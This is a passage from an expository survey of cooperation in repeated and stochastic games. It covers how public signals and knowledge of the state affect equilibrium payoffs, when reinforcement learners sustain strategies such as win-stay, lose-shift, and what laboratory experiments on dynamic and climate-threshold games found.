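Kloosterman (2015), in *Public information in Markov games*, studied games that change over time while players receive public signals about the games to come. The players see each other's actions but can't influence which game comes next. Kloosterman proved that if payoffs satisfy a curvature condition, more informative signals can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs but never add to it, at any discount factor.

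The result applies to strongly symmetric equilibria, in which all players take the same action after every history, even during punishments. This restriction excludes arrangements such as the exchange of favours described above. Under a stricter curvature condition, Kloosterman extended the result to all subgame perfect equilibria.

This section uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition of "more informative", in which one signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. A forecast that is right 90% of the time is more informative than one that is right 75% of the time, because reversing the better forecast at random 18.75% of the time lowers its accuracy to 75%. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. For example, a forecast that is always right about droughts but useless about floods is neither more nor less informative than one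 with the opposite strengths.

Curvature determines whether players earn more by knowing which state they are in or by facing the average state. In the example with two firms, the monopoly profit s²/4 curves upwards. Profit averages 2.5 across a slump and a boom but is only 2.25 at average demand, so firms gain by telling the two apart. However, the threat of punishment can sustain profit only up to a limit. Above this limit, higher demand no longer adds to profit, so the curve becomes flat. Firms that learn they are in a boom then gain nothing from the extra demand, while in slumps they still earn less than they would at average demand.

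Kloosterman's curvature condition can ensure that this second effect dominates. He found that when the condition fails, less informative signals can still make higher payoffs possible, but only at some discount factors. Similarly, in the table above, ignorance raises profits at δ = 0.55 and 0.60 but lowers them at 0.65. Kloosterman later tested the effect of such signals in the laboratory, in *An Experimental Study of Public Information in the Asymmetric Partnership Game* (2019).

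### Evidence of what others did

In all these examples, players see exactly what the others did in the past. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studied a fixed, known game in which players see only a noisy signal of past actions. He proved that the set of equilibrium payoffs expands when this signal becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense. More information therefore has the opposite effect from the one in Kloosterman's theorem.

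Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose that players can't observe each other's actions, even indirectly through their payoffs. After each round, both see a public signal. It is normally good if both cooperated and bad if anyone defected, but it is wrong with probability η. The players cooperate until they see a bad signal. A public lottery then decides whether they defect for ever, with a probability just high enough to deter defection. If they are patient enough, each earns an average of

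2 − η/(1 − 2η).

The equilibrium payoff is 1.5 at η = 0.25 and 1.875 at η = 0.1. Nobody defects deliberately in this equilibrium, so false alarms cause all of the lost payoff. With a better signal, players can deter defection with fewer wrongful punishments.

The whole set of payoffs expands because players with the better signal can always recreate the worse one. If their signal has η = 0.1, they can agree to reverse it at random 18.75% of the time, which turns it into one with η = 0.25. They can therefore still achieve anything they could with the worse signal.

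Players who know the cost of cooperating can't ignore this information in the same way. Whatever they have agreed, each still knows when the cost is high that defecting saves 2. Knowing what the other player did last round doesn't change what anyone gains by defecting now, so no player has a reason to respond to details that everyone else ignores. Information about the cost can therefore weaken cooperation by changing how attractive defection is compared with the punishment, while information about past actions strengthens cooperation by making punishments more accurate.

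Kandori's result compares what is possible in equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that players will use a better signal well. Much of the later theory assumes public strategies, which depend only on what everyone has seen. In *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, Kandori and Obara (2006) showed that players can sometimes earn higher payoffs with the same signals by also basing their choices on their own past actions, which the others can't observe.

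### When the environment is itself the evidence

In a stochastic game, players can learn about both the value of cooperating and each other's conduct from the same observation. A herder who finds the pasture depleted learns that cooperating is now worth less, and also that the neighbour may have overgrazed it. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2025) studies how better evidence of conduct affects such games. In its model, players always know the state but see only a public signal of each other's actions. The next state is further evidence, since it may depend on those actions.

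At a fixed discount factor, Kandori's result doesn't fully carry over to stochastic games. Kim and Obara cite a 2019 counterexample by Kim in which the set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks even though the signal and the next state together become more informative. To recreate the less informative evidence, players may sometimes have to treat a rich pasture as if it were depleted. They can do this when deciding whom to blame, but the punishment or reward they planned for a depleted pasture may not be possible on a rich one.

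Kim and Obara proved that this problem disappears in the limit as δ approaches 1, under some technical conditions. If the players can't get stuck in some of the states, the current state hardly affects what very patient players can earn in the long run. The table summarizes how better evidence affects the set of equilibrium payoffs in such games.

| How the evidence improves | At a fixed δ | As δ approaches 1 |
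|---|---|---|
| The signal is better for every possible change of state | Expands or stays the same | Expands or stays the same |
| The signal and the next state are better when taken together | May shrink | Expands or stays the same |
| The evidence is better only on some occasions | May shrink | Expands or stays the same |

The donation game above, which has only one state, illustrates the last row. One signal always arrives and has η = 0.25, while another has η = 0.1 but arrives only one time in ten. Neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense. At δ = 0.8, players with the frequent signal can earn 1.5 each, while players with the rare one can't deter defection with this kind of punishment. At δ = 0.9, players with the rare signal can deter defection and earn 1.875 each, because they are patient enough to wait for good evidence and can punish more severely when it comes.

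These results suggest that hiding the state is riskier when players can't observe each other directly. If fishers can't watch one another's boats, hiding the size of the stock conceals how tempting it is to overfish, but it also removes evidence that someone has done so. The results don't settle whether players should know the state, because Kim and Obara's players always do.

### Where the distinction fails

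Information about the temptation to defect sometimes helps cooperation. If the higher cost in the first example is raised from 2 to 2.8, uninformed players need δ ≥ 0.63 to cooperate, because they must be willing to bear an average cost of 1.9. Informed players can still cooperate in low-cost rounds when δ ≥ 1/2. For δ between 1/2 and 0.63, information therefore raises the cooperation rate from zero to one half. It lowers the rate only for δ between 0.63 and 0.72, where uninformed players always cooperate and informed players still can't do so in high-cost rounds.

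More accurate observation can also hurt cooperation when each player receives different information. Kim and Obara point to work by Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) in which greater transparency can hinder collusion among firms with private signals. A firm that knows more about its market can undercut its rivals at a more profitable time and price. Kandori's argument doesn't cover this case because it relies on all players seeing the same signal and agreeing on how to respond to it.

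The temptation to defect and the value of future cooperation may also rise and fall together. If booms tend to last, a firm that sees high demand has more to gain by undercutting now but also more to lose later. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model with persistent demand, the intermediary reveals more after a period of low demand, when firms expect to gain less from undercutting.

Finally, the harm from knowing the cost depends on how severe the punishment is. With endless punishment, the harm in the first example disappears once δ reaches 4/7, but with short punishments it can persist however patient the players are. Suppose b = 3.2 and both players use WSLS, which punishes a defection for only one round. A defector loses an average of 1.7 in the next round. This deters uninformed players, who expect to save 1.5 by defecting, but not informed players in an expensive round, who save 2. This problem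 doesn't arise in Kleshnina and colleagues' games, because cooperating costs the same in both states, so the benefit of ignorance in their census comes from something else.

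## Agents that learn from their own rewards

Reinforcement learners adjust their behavior based on their own rewards, which keep changing because their co-players are learning too. Even so, roughly the same cooperative strategies are stable for learners and for rational players. Whether learners reach these strategies, and how long they keep using them, depends on how often they explore and how many rounds they average over.

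### Which policies are stable

A policy lists an agent's preferred action in every situation it can observe. Geng and colleagues derived a test for whether learners who all follow a given policy will keep following it. The test is to calculate, for each situation, the total discounted reward from cooperating now and from defecting now, assuming that everyone follows the policy afterwards. The policy is stable if the action it prescribes earns strictly more in every situation, because learning then corrects small errors in the agents' estimates.

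The table shows the test applied to two WSLS players with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, when exploration is very rare.

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | WSLS prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both did the same | 20 | 19.2 | cooperate |
| Only one cooperated | 15.2 | 18 | defect |

WSLS passes the test because the prescribed action has the higher value in both rows. In the first row, cooperating is better by δ(b − c) − c, or 0.8, so the test gives the familiar condition δ > c/(b − c). At δ = 0.4, the values in the first row would be 3.33 for cooperating and 3.53 for defecting, and the agents would learn to defect after mutual cooperation.

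TFT fails at every δ because retaliating after a defection and cooperating otherwise is never best in all four situations. As among rational players, a patient agent that is due to retaliate does better by cooperating, which ends the alternating defections. Cooperating has the same advantage in the other three situations, so the agent learns to cooperate whatever the co-player did, and its policy becomes ALLC. If δ is below c/b, defecting is better in all four situations and the policy becomes ALLD.

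Geng and colleagues' conditions for very rare exploration are as follows.

| What agents observe | Policy | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round's actions | ALLD | always stable | any δ |
| Last round's actions | GRIM | δ > c/b | δ > 0.33 |
| Last round's actions | WSLS | δ > c/(b − c) | δ > 0.5 |
| Last round's actions | TFT or ALLC | never stable | none |
| Reputations, under image scoring | Help only good recipients | δq > c/b | q > 0.37 at δ = 0.9 |

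TFT's failure depends on agents learning one action at a time. Geng and colleagues also studied agents that choose among 100 complete reactive strategies and judge each by its long-run payoff against the current population. With b = 5 and c = 1, these agents moved from ALLD to TFT and then to a generous TFT that forgives about a quarter of defections. They then cycled among generous TFT, ALLC and a strategy that does the opposite of TFT, while cooperation stayed close to 100%. This kind of learning resembles imitation because whole strategies compete on their total payoffs, and it produces a similar sequence of strategies.

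The condition for reputation depends on an assumption by Geng and colleagues that agents always refuse bad recipients and learn only how to treat good ones. Without this assumption, an agent that found it worthwhile to help good recipients would learn to help bad ones too, and discrimination would disappear. This is because image scoring ignores whom an agent refused, so refusing a bad recipient loses the agent as much future help as refusing a good one.

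The leading eight norms don't need this assumption, since they allow good players to refuse to cooperate with bad ones. If everyone knows everyone's reputation, all eight are stable for learners when δ > c/b. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn each of the eight strategies. However, these agents never disagree about who is good, and such disagreement undermined most of the eight among imitators.

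### Why unconditional cooperation can be stable

In a fixed game, ALLC, the strategy of always cooperating, can't pass the test. An ALLC co-player cooperates whatever the agent does, so the agent gains c by defecting and loses nothing.

The pasture game is different because the environment responds even if the co-player doesn't. Suppose the benefit is b₁ = 3 on the rich pasture and b₂ = 1.5 on the depleted one, and both agents always cooperate. An agent that defects once earns 3 instead of 2. In the next round the pasture is depleted, so mutual cooperation pays 0.5 instead of 2. After that round the pasture is rich again. The agent has gained c and lost b₁ − b₂ one round later, and always cooperating is stable if

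δ > c/(b₁ − b₂).

Here the discount factor δ must exceed 0.67. The same inequality applies on the depleted pasture, where cooperating lowers the current payoff by c and raises the next round's payoff by b₁ − b₂. If b₁ − b₂ is less than c, no discount factor is high enough.

Agents that see only the state can also cooperate through a second policy, cooperating on the rich pasture and defecting on the depleted one. This policy requires only δ > c/b₁, or 0.33, because a defection leads to permanent mutual defection. Geng and colleagues point out that this makes it a counterpart of GRIM. Like GRIM, it can't recover from accidents. In simulations with b₁ = 5, b₂ = 2 and δ = 0.999, agents that initially defected learned to cooperate in both states.

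In larger groups, each agent has less influence on the environment. Geng and colleagues modelled a public goods game with k players and a multiplication factor of r₁ in the better state and r₂ in the worse one. The chance that the better state deteriorates equals the share of defectors, and the worse state recovers only if everyone cooperates. A lone defector saves c(1 − r₁/k) and, with probability 1/k, reduces everyone's next payoff by c(r₁ − r₂). Always cooperating is then stable if

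k < r₁ + δ(r₁ − r₂),

provided that δ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1. With factors of 2.8 and 1.2 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 4.2, so groups of up to four can sustain cooperation. If the environment recovers only one time in five when everyone cooperates, the limit rises to 7.9, because a defector then expects to suffer the damage for longer.

### Patience and the risk of collapse

Some environmental damage is too severe to model as a smaller benefit from cooperating. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) studied a stochastic game, motivated by climate change, in which a group risks a collapse. Their agents use actor-critic learning, which stores the probability of each action separately from estimates of value. Geng and colleagues proved that their stability test also applies to actor-critic learning.

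In *On Caring for the Future under Risk of Collapse*, Barfuss describes how agents who care enough about the future can face a different game, where cooperating is in their own interest, if the collapse is sufficiently severe and distant in time.

A simple version shows how. Suppose N actors play a public goods game with multiplication factor r. If everyone defects, the environment collapses with probability p per round, and each actor contributes an equal share of that risk. After a collapse every actor loses L per round, whatever they do, until the environment recovers, which happens with probability q per round. Defecting saves an actor almost the whole cost c when N is large, but adds p/N to the risk of collapse. If the others cooperate, cooperating is worthwhile when

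L/N > c(1 − δ + δq)/(δp).

With c = 1, p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the right side is 0.81 at δ = 0.9 and 0.30 at δ = 0.99. In a group of 100, the collapse must therefore reduce each actor's payoff by about 80 per round in the first case and about 30 in the second.

If the others defect, the collapse is likely to come anyway, so preventing it is worth less. The threshold for cooperating is then exactly c higher than when the others cooperate. At δ = 0.9, the two thresholds are 0.81 and 1.81. Defecting is always best below 0.81, and cooperating is always best above 1.81, which is the "comedy" of the title. Between the two, actors do best by doing what the others do.

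The factor r doesn't appear in these thresholds. This matches Barfuss and colleagues' finding that in large groups, the critical impact of the collapse per actor no longer depends on how productive contributions are, even though productivity usually determines how hard a public goods dilemma is. In a large group facing collapse, an actor's contribution matters mainly because it lowers the risk.

### What exploration does to these conditions

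Learners have to explore, and the other agent cannot tell an exploratory defection from a deliberate one. Let ε now be the exploration rate, the probability that an agent picks an action at random. Half of these picks match the preferred action, so the corresponding error rate is ε/2. The table gives the values of δ for which each policy is stable under Geng and colleagues' exact conditions, with b = 3 and c = 1 in the fixed game and b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1.5 in the pasture game.

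| Policy | Very rare exploration | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | above 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.97 | 0.46 to 0.96 |
| WSLS | above 0.50 | above 0.65 | above 0.89 |
| Cooperate only on the rich pasture | above 0.33 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.44 to 0.95 |
| Always cooperate on the pasture | above 0.67 | above 0.74 | above 0.82 |

Exploration raises the lower limits on δ because it interrupts future cooperation, making that cooperation less valuable. Once ε exceeds about 0.23, WSLS is no longer stable at any δ.

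Agents can also be too patient to keep playing GRIM. Two GRIM players who have fallen into mutual defection return to cooperation only if both happen to cooperate in the same round. A very patient agent therefore gains by abandoning GRIM and cooperating in every round until the other cooperates by accident. With b = 5 and 1% exploration, this is true for any δ above 0.985. In Geng and colleagues' simulations with these values and δ = 0.999, agents learned WSLS instead.

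### Cooperation that only looks stable

Q-learners sometimes cooperate for a long time although defecting would earn them more. Suppose two agents play the donation game repeatedly but remember nothing and observe nothing. Each has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Neither agent can respond to the other, so mutual defection is the only policy that passes the stability test. Yet Geng and colleagues found that if the agents start with the same, sufficiently optimistic estimates, they can settle into cooperating most of the time as long as

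ε < 1 − √(c/b),

which is 0.42 for b = 3 and c = 1.

Agents that explore little can prefer cooperation most of the time because each agent updates only its estimate for the action it takes. While both agents prefer cooperation, they rarely try defection, so their estimate for it changes slowly. When it eventually overtakes the estimate for cooperation, both start to defect. Their rewards drop, and the estimate for defection falls quickly. The estimate for cooperation has hardly changed, so it is soon the higher of the two again. At an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, the agents prefer cooperation 97% of the time. With enough exploration, however, they update both estimates regularly and learn to defect.

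Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show how long such cooperation can last. Their agents also have no memory, but they explore by choosing an action more often the higher its estimate is, rather than by picking at random with a fixed probability. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited, and δ was 0.8. In one run, two agents that began by cooperating 90% and 70% of the time soon seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation. Their cooperation collapsed after about two million rounds, and they ended up alternating indefinitely between more and less cooperation.

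Goll and colleagues explain the oscillations by the same difference in how often agents update their estimates. If one agent begins to cooperate more, the other's rewards rise. Because the other agent mostly defects, it attributes the increase to defection and defects even more. This lowers the first agent's rewards, and later the roles reverse. When δ is above about 0.75, agents that start out even slightly different never settle. Widely used approximations miss this behaviour because they assume that agents update all their estimates equally often. They predict that the same agents will settle at a cooperation rate of 23% within a few hundred rounds.

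A high cooperation rate late in a long simulation is therefore weak evidence that cooperation is stable. A better test is whether an agent could gain by defecting. When two sufficiently patient win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players cooperate, either would lose by defecting because the other would respond. Agents without memory can't respond, so others can gain by defecting against them.

### Getting out of mutual defection

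ALLD is stable at any δ in a fixed game, so patience makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that agents find it. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that agents can learn to switch from ALLD to WSLS in self-play, where both players use the same table of estimates. The proof requires that players remember the last round and that δ > c/(b − c), the condition under which WSLS is stable.

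The simplest version has no exploration and relies on optimistic starting estimates. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, it goes as follows:

1. The players start with mutual defection and earn 0 in each round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 0.
2. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started between 0 and 9.5. Once the estimate for defecting drops below it, both players cooperate and earn 2.
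3. They still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between the two. Starting with a round of defection, this alternation is worth 9.5, and their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards that value.
4. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started between 9.5 and 20, the value of cooperating for ever. When the estimate for defecting falls below it, both players keep cooperating. They have learned WSLS.

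Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to players who explore. They were motivated by price-setting software, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices for customers. Earlier theory mostly dealt with agents that have no memory and so can't punish a price cut. WSLS players are able to punish one, so their high prices don't depend on poor estimates.

Self-play makes it easier to escape mutual defection because both players switch to cooperating in the same round. If only one of two separate learners tried cooperating, it would earn −1 and the other would earn 3, so both would learn that defecting is better.

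Chance can also get learners out of mutual defection. Geng and colleagues studied agents that collect a batch of B experiences before each update and average over them. The typical fluctuation in these averages is proportional to 1/√B, so smaller batches produce larger fluctuations. The researchers examined the effect in a single-round stag hunt that pays 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating alone. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable in this game. Agents that started out defecting switched to cooperation sooner when their batches were small.

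Chance helps cooperation in this game because the rewards for cooperating vary more. Agents that normally defect earn either 0 or 4 when they occasionally cooperate, so a few lucky encounters can make cooperating look better than it is. Agents that normally cooperate earn either 1 or 2 when they try defecting, so luck is much less likely to mislead them. The rates of switching in either direction fall exponentially with the batch size, but when exploration is rare, the exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times as large as the one for leaving defection.

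This noise selects between outcomes that are already stable, so it can't make cooperation last in a single-round donation game, where mutual defection is the only stable outcome. In repeated and two-state donation games, where cooperation can be stable, Geng and colleagues credit the same noise with moving their agents away from defection. They also found that learners on networks cooperated sooner when they had fewer neighbours, which they attribute to smaller batches. Among imitators, sparse networks help for a different reason, which is that cooperators mostly meet each other.

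### When many agents share one policy

Engineers often train many agents with a single shared policy to save time and data. The two players in Bertrand and colleagues' proof benefit from sharing, but it can undermine cooperation in a large population. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a donation game with its four neighbours. All the agents used one neural network, rather than a table, to estimate the value of each action from the last actions of the agent and its neighbours. The value of c varied, but b − c was always 1.

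The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and the collapse was worst when the reward for defecting was highest. Weng and Lee measured cooperation after switching off learning, so the agents had learned a less cooperative policy and were not just making exploratory moves. The network's representations of situations that called for cooperation and those that called for defection had become harder to tell apart, and its estimated values for the two actions had moved closer together.

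Cooperation held up better when Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own neural network. It also survived more exploration when the agents could observe how far training had progressed and how much everyone was exploring. Without that information, an agent can't tell whether a neighbour defected by policy or at random. Cooperation did not survive when the agents were arranged on random networks. The payoffs stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how sharing a policy would affect agents that can damage their environment.

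### What learners see of each other's actions

Two studies varied what Q-learners know about other agents' behaviour. In the first, Ku and colleagues gave agents on a grid between 1 and 12 neighbours and showed them how many had just cooperated. The game was easy, with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. On networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others, it was highest among agents with four.

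Agents with one neighbour cooperated only when they explored. With three neighbours, they typically cooperated for about 6 rounds in a row and then defected for about 15. With twelve, they cooperated for a single round at a time and changed their action in 14% of rounds, far more often than exploration alone would cause. Ku and colleagues conclude that these agents had too many situations to learn about. An agent with twelve neighbours has thirteen rows in its table, and it rarely encounters the situations in which most neighbours cooperate. Patience mattered more than the number of neighbours, since agents almost never cooperated when δ was 0.7 or less, however many neighbours they had.

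The number of neighbours is an imperfect measure of information, because it also changes the game. An agent with twelve neighbours plays with all twelve, and each of them has eleven other partners to respond to. That would make reciprocity harder even for agents with perfect tables. To isolate the effect of information, an experiment would have to keep the partners the same and vary how many of their actions an agent can see.

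The second study, *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception* (Zheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by having only two players. Each player sees just one of the two actions from the last round. The study compares three arrangements in donation games with b = 1 + c and δ = 0.9.

| What the players see | Result |
|---|---|
| Each sees the other's action | Cooperation is unstable even when c is small |
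| Each sees their own action | Cooperation is stable up to c of about 0.22, and depends on the starting estimates up to about 0.32 |
| Both see the same player's action | Cooperation emerges, breaks down and returns |

The first result is consistent with the stability test. Players who see only the other player's action can follow tit-for-tat (TFT) but not win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) or grim trigger (GRIM), and TFT isn't stable for learners.

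Zheng and colleagues call the third arrangement asymmetric, because one player sees their own action and the other sees their co-player's. It produced the most cooperation only when c was above 0.26. At c = 0.3, the cooperation rate was about 25%, compared with 15% when each player saw their own action. Below 0.26, players who each saw their own action cooperated more, but asymmetric pairs reached cooperation about ten times as fast. When each player sees only their own action, both have to try cooperating in the same round to escape mutual defection. In an asymmetric pair, both see the same player's action, so that player alone can change what both respond to.

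The players in this arrangement have different information, but neither has more than the other. The arrangement's advantage seems to come from giving them a common signal. It therefore differs from pairing a well-informed fisher with a poorly informed one, where the better-informed player could exploit the other.

Neither study includes an environmental state, so neither shows whether knowing the state helps cooperation. Geng and colleagues' learners see either the state or the last round's actions, never both, so their results don't answer the question either. We can't assume that the benefit of ignorance found among imitators extends to learners, because it depended partly on near-copies of WSLS spreading by chance, and learners don't copy one another. Testing for this benefit would require running Q-learners with the same memory of past actions in the same stochastic game, once with the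 state visible and once with it hidden.

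## What people do in laboratory versions of these games

Experimenters can build a repeated game much as theory describes it. They pair participants anonymously by computer, pay them according to their points, and continue to another round with a known probability δ. Participants usually play many such games with changing partners, so researchers can separate how people respond to one partner from what they learn over a session.

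### The fixed game

Rossetti and Hilbe conclude from their review that the models are good at predicting when people cooperate, but not at predicting which strategies they use. People cooperate more when another round is more likely, when mutual cooperation pays more and when exploiting a cooperator pays less.

It also matters how risky cooperation is. Rossetti and Hilbe point to studies in which people cooperated more when cooperation was risk-dominant, meaning that GRIM earns more than ALLD against a partner who is equally likely to use either. In the donation game this requires

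δ ≥ 2c/(b + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, GRIM is an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/3, but it does better than ALLD against a partner equally likely to play either strategy only when δ is above 1/2. At δ = 0.4, a GRIM player averages 0.7 against such a partner and an ALLD player averages 0.9. Two GRIM players could sustain cooperation at this δ, but each has to trust the other to cooperate from the start.

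When everyone knows which round is the last, theory predicts defection throughout. People learn to defect early in games of two or four rounds. In longer games they typically cooperate until three or four rounds before the end, and experience doesn't seem to change that pattern much. In one online study that Rossetti and Hilbe describe, people played ten-round games over 20 days, and cooperation still stayed high until round eight. Cooperating makes sense if people think their partner might be a conditional cooperator, because they then benefit from keeping the partner cooperating for a while.

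In games without a known end, most people seem to use TFT, GRIM or ALLD. There is little evidence that they use WSLS, the strategy that usually wins in evolutionary simulations. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that WSLS may be hard for a partner to understand, because it returns to cooperation after a mistake only once both players have defected. The lack of evidence for WSLS raises doubts about how well models of changing environments describe people, since WSLS sustains much of the cooperation in those models.

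Strategies are hard to identify, however. Two people who cooperate in every round could be using TFT, GRIM, WSLS or ALLC. Mistakes help to tell these apart, so some experimenters have the computer occasionally reverse a person's choice. Even a low error rate reduces cooperation. People also become more lenient and look further back than one round, often treating a first defection as an accident.

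Leniency can cancel out the benefit of better evidence. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), 144 students each played seven games with δ = 0.8. The average payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 18 and c = 8, plus 16 points per round. Partners could chat for two minutes before each game. After each round, both saw a signal of each player's action, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time.

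In one treatment the errors were independent, while in the other the two signals always matched if both players had done the same thing, so different signals meant that exactly one of them had defected. A GRIM player could then ignore matching signals and punish only when the signals differed. With this rule, cooperation is an equilibrium for δ above 0.54. GRIM with independent signals needs a δ of 0.81, slightly higher than the one used in the experiment.

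More than half of the participants in the second treatment used strategies based on whether the signals matched, mostly this version of GRIM. But they didn't cooperate more than participants with independent signals. The GRIM players punished often and never forgave, while people who couldn't be sure of a defection tended to overlook it.

### When chance changes the game

If payoffs vary from round to round, a player's willingness to cooperate should depend on which games are likely to come next. *Cooperation in stochastic games* (Kloosterman, 2019) tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random element. With enough experience, participants cooperated more in the treatments where expectations about future games favoured cooperation.

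The equilibria in this experiment could involve cooperating in some games and defecting in others. Kloosterman found some evidence that people followed such a pattern, but stronger evidence that they responded to what had happened before. They continued to cooperate even in games where no equilibrium involved cooperation.

If people keep cooperating out of habit in rounds where the cost of cooperating is high, knowing the cost should hurt them less than it hurts the rational players described earlier.

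### When players change the game themselves

Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, asked whether people take into account how their own actions affect the state. They kept the payoffs in each state the same and varied only the transition rule, which determines the next state. Their 252 participants, 42 in each of six treatments, played 15 games with δ = 0.75. Everyone knew the current state and the transition rule.

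In the low state, each player earned 100 cents from mutual cooperation, 60 from mutual defection and 125 from exploiting a cooperator. In the high state, mutual cooperation paid 180 and mutual defection 150. The high state had an easy and a difficult version. In the difficult one, exploiting a cooperator paid 50 cents more than in the easy one, and being exploited paid 50 cents less.

When players controlled the state, the transition vector was (1, 1, 0; 1, 0, 0), so both had to cooperate to reach the high state, and they stayed there until both defected. In the other treatments, the state either was drawn once and fixed for the whole game, or started low and was drawn at random in each later round.

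A player who defects in the high state loses future earnings if the partner responds by defecting forever. When the state is fixed, the defector loses 30 cents in every later round, or 90 cents in total after discounting. When players control the state, their mutual defection also sends them back to the low state, which raises the loss to about 290 cents. The table compares these losses with how often people cooperated in the last five games.

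| What determined the state | Later loss from defecting in the high state | Cooperation, easy version | Cooperation, difficult version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the whole game | 90 cents | 60% | 35% |
| Random draw each round | 105 cents | 56% | 38% |
| The players' actions | about 290 cents | 63% | 61% |

In the easy version, players lose more than they gain by defecting under all three rules, and cooperation rates don't differ significantly between the rules. In the difficult version, defecting costs players more than it gains them only when they control the state. The greater temptation to defect cut cooperation by 25 and 18 percentage points under the other two rules, but by only 2 points when players controlled the state.

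People therefore respond to their own influence on the environment, and many seemed to understand that influence from the start. In their first decision, 76% of those who controlled the state cooperated, compared with 38% to 64% of people who started in the low state under the other rules.

This supports the idea that a defector who damages the environment faces a second loss, but it only partially tests Kleshnina and colleagues' model or the similar one by Hilbe and colleagues. Cooperation was always possible in the low state on its own, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback can sustain cooperation when neither state's game would do so alone. The experiment also had no built-in mistakes, which separate GRIM from WSLS in the models.

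Vespa and Wilson found that past play strongly influenced choices under every rule. Among people who had cooperated in both of the first two rounds and controlled the state, about 96% cooperated in the third round if their partner had also cooperated in the second. If the partner had defected, only 24% did so in the easy version and 17% in the difficult one. A simple strategy of cooperating until someone defects matched between 74% and 88% of choices in the first five rounds of the late games. This comparison allows the strategy to defect in the high state in games where cooperation there was impossible in equilibrium. Other conditional strategies could produce many of the same choices.

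### Distrust spreads from one state to another

People don't treat the states as separately as a rational player might. When Vespa and Wilson fixed the state for the whole game, the low-state games were identical in the easy and difficult versions. Cooperation in these games was similar across the two versions at first, but by the last five games, both players cooperated in the first round of 55% of them in the easy version and only 32% in the difficult one. People learned to cooperate less in the low state after experience with the high state, where cooperation was harder.

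The same thing happened within games when the state changed at random. Of the pairs who cooperated in the first round and were in the low state again in the fifth, 79% were still cooperating in the easy version, but only 43% in the difficult one. A pair could cooperate in the low state, see a defection in the high state, and then fail to resume cooperating when the low state returned.

Kloosterman, by contrast, found that cooperation carried over into games where it wasn't an equilibrium. A partner's behaviour in one state seems to affect how much cooperation people expect in other states, and can either raise or lower it.

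*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* points to a similar spillover between games that people play at the same time. A player could give up 2 points to give a partner 4 points in one game and 3 points in the other. Participants played at least 20 rounds. In the more valuable game, people cooperated 78.6% of the time if it was their only game, 60.5% if they also played the less valuable game with the same partner, and 62.4% if they played the less valuable game with someone else. Each of these figures comes from a small sample (n between 29 and 36). The drop was about as large when the second game was with a different partner, so reciprocity between two partners can't fully explain it.

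The predicted benefit of ignorance depends partly on informed players whose strategies differ from WSLS only in situations that rarely arise. People whose behaviour in one state spills over into the other are unlikely to make such fine distinctions.

### Not knowing where the danger lies

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied groups whose contributions had to reach a threshold to avoid a catastrophic loss. Groups usually reached the threshold when they knew what it was, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain over a wide range.

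Suppose, for example, that missing the threshold costs each member 15, and contributing one more unit costs the contributor 1. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the group has reached 149, the last unit saves its contributor 15. If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 101 to 200, one more unit lowers the risk of missing it by only one percentage point. That is worth only 0.15 to the contributor, so each member prefers to leave contributing to others.

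One more unit is worth its cost only if the threshold could take at most 15 values. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of possible thresholds and found a similarly sharp change. Groups tended to avoid the catastrophe when the range was narrow and to fail once it was somewhat wider. Reducing the uncertainty slightly may therefore have no effect unless it makes the range narrow enough.

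These groups didn't know what would happen if they contributed a given amount. Similarly, a herder may see that the pasture is rich but not know how many more animals would ruin it. Players who don't know the present state can still know exactly how their actions change the environment. Threshold uncertainty hurts cooperation because it makes each contribution less likely to be decisive, whereas hiding the state stops players from choosing a different action in each state. Barrett and Dannenberg's results therefore don't contradict the idea that not knowing the state can help cooperation.

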